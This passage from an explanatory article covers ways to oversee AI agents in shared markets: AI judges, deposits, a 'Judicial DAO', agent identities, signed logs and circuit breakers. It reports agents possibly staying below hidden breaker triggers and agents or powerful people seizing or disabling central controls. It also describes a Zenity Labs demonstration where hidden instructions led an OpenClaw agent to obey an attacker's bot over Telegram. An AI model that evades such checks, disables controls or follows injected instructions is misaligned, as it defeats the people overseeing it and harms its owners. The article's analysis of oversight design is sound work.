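The same closed market would use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A contract would specify the payment for a job and limits on the agent, such as how much computing power it may use and which data it must not access. An ordinary program can't judge whether complicated work meets these terms, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge that returns a pass or a fail. If the work fails, the contract would withhold payment and alert the people or systems responsible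 for oversight.

Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would also have to pay a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. This is useful when agents have different owners, because the money is already available when the overseer rules, so the injured party doesn't have to pursue an owner in another country.

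The deposit has to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose breaking the rules would gain an owner *G*, and the overseer catches a share *p* of violations but also wrongly condemns a share *q* of honest agents. If the deposit *D* is all the owner can lose, following the rules pays better on average when

(*p* − *q*)*D* > *G*

If *G* is $1,000, *p* is 80% and *q* is 5%, the deposit has to exceed about $1,333. At that level, mistaken rulings would cost an honest owner about $67 per task on average. Small owners might not be able to afford the deposit, and money can't restore work if the only copy has been deleted.

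Ruan proposes something closer to a court, a "Judicial DAO" that would decide disputes between agents from different enterprises. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through rules written into shared software. The system could punish an agent by taking its deposit and suspending its payments. Ruan illustrates the design with a worked-out scenario of an international financial settlement, not a trial of a running system.

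Ruan acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet explain when participants would accept the decisions of such a body. This is a serious gap for agents with different owners, because the court could keep a deposit it already held but couldn't make an owner who rejected its authority obey a further order.

The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested worked in games where the software had access to every move. Neither the proposal for Ruan's court nor the one for an AI judge reports a comparable test in a dispute over real work.

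### Identity, logs and access

A suspension achieves little if the agent can return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity.

The open internet is far from this. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Technical standards for digital identities are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central provider to tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Current systems work around this by making identities expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents.

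Payment systems have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved recognise when an agent has made a purchase for a cardholder. A bank that can identify these payments could in principle block them during a dispute, although that isn't the service's stated purpose.

A ruling also needs a record that both sides trust. In the kind of ledger Tomašev and colleagues propose, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Each owner can also sign the record of its own agents' actions. Reid and colleagues note that a signature commits the owner to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the actions took place. If two signed records conflict, the arbiter needs independent evidence, such as the platform's own history of changes.

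According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for assessing agent systems, already requires logging the full chain of agents' actions. These logs would help an arbiter reconstruct a conflict, but to stop one, someone still needs control over the disputed files, accounts or payments.

### Objections to a central switch

A halt also stops agents that aren't involved in the conflict. If a market with 10,000 agents shuts down for ten minutes because two of them are fighting, the other 9,998 lose 99,980 agent-minutes of work. False alarms add to these losses. A breaker that checks the market once a minute and trips wrongly once in a thousand checks would halt it about 1.4 times a day. Both problems are reasons to freeze only the disputed item first, and to stop the whole market only if the conflict spreads.

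Whoever controls the switch that pauses agents could use it to protect an ally or shut out a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. They recommend several independent overseers with authority to investigate and intervene.

Following the advice to hide the breaker's triggers would keep agents from staying just below them, but it would also make abuse of the breaker harder to detect. The operator could let independent auditors see the triggers and publish its reasons after each halt, so that owners have some way to challenge the halt.

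Owners may also move their agents to markets without these controls, because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements to prevent such havens, along with safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. An agent can also leave without its owner's decision. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, hidden instructions caused an OpenClaw agent to open a new chat connection and obey an attacker's bot over Telegram. A breaker on the original platform wouldn't have covered that conversation.

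The threat of losing access works best on owners with something to lose. A seller that depends on a marketplace for its customers has a strong reason to accept the marketplace's rulings, while an anonymous agent with no deposit and no regular customers can go elsewhere.
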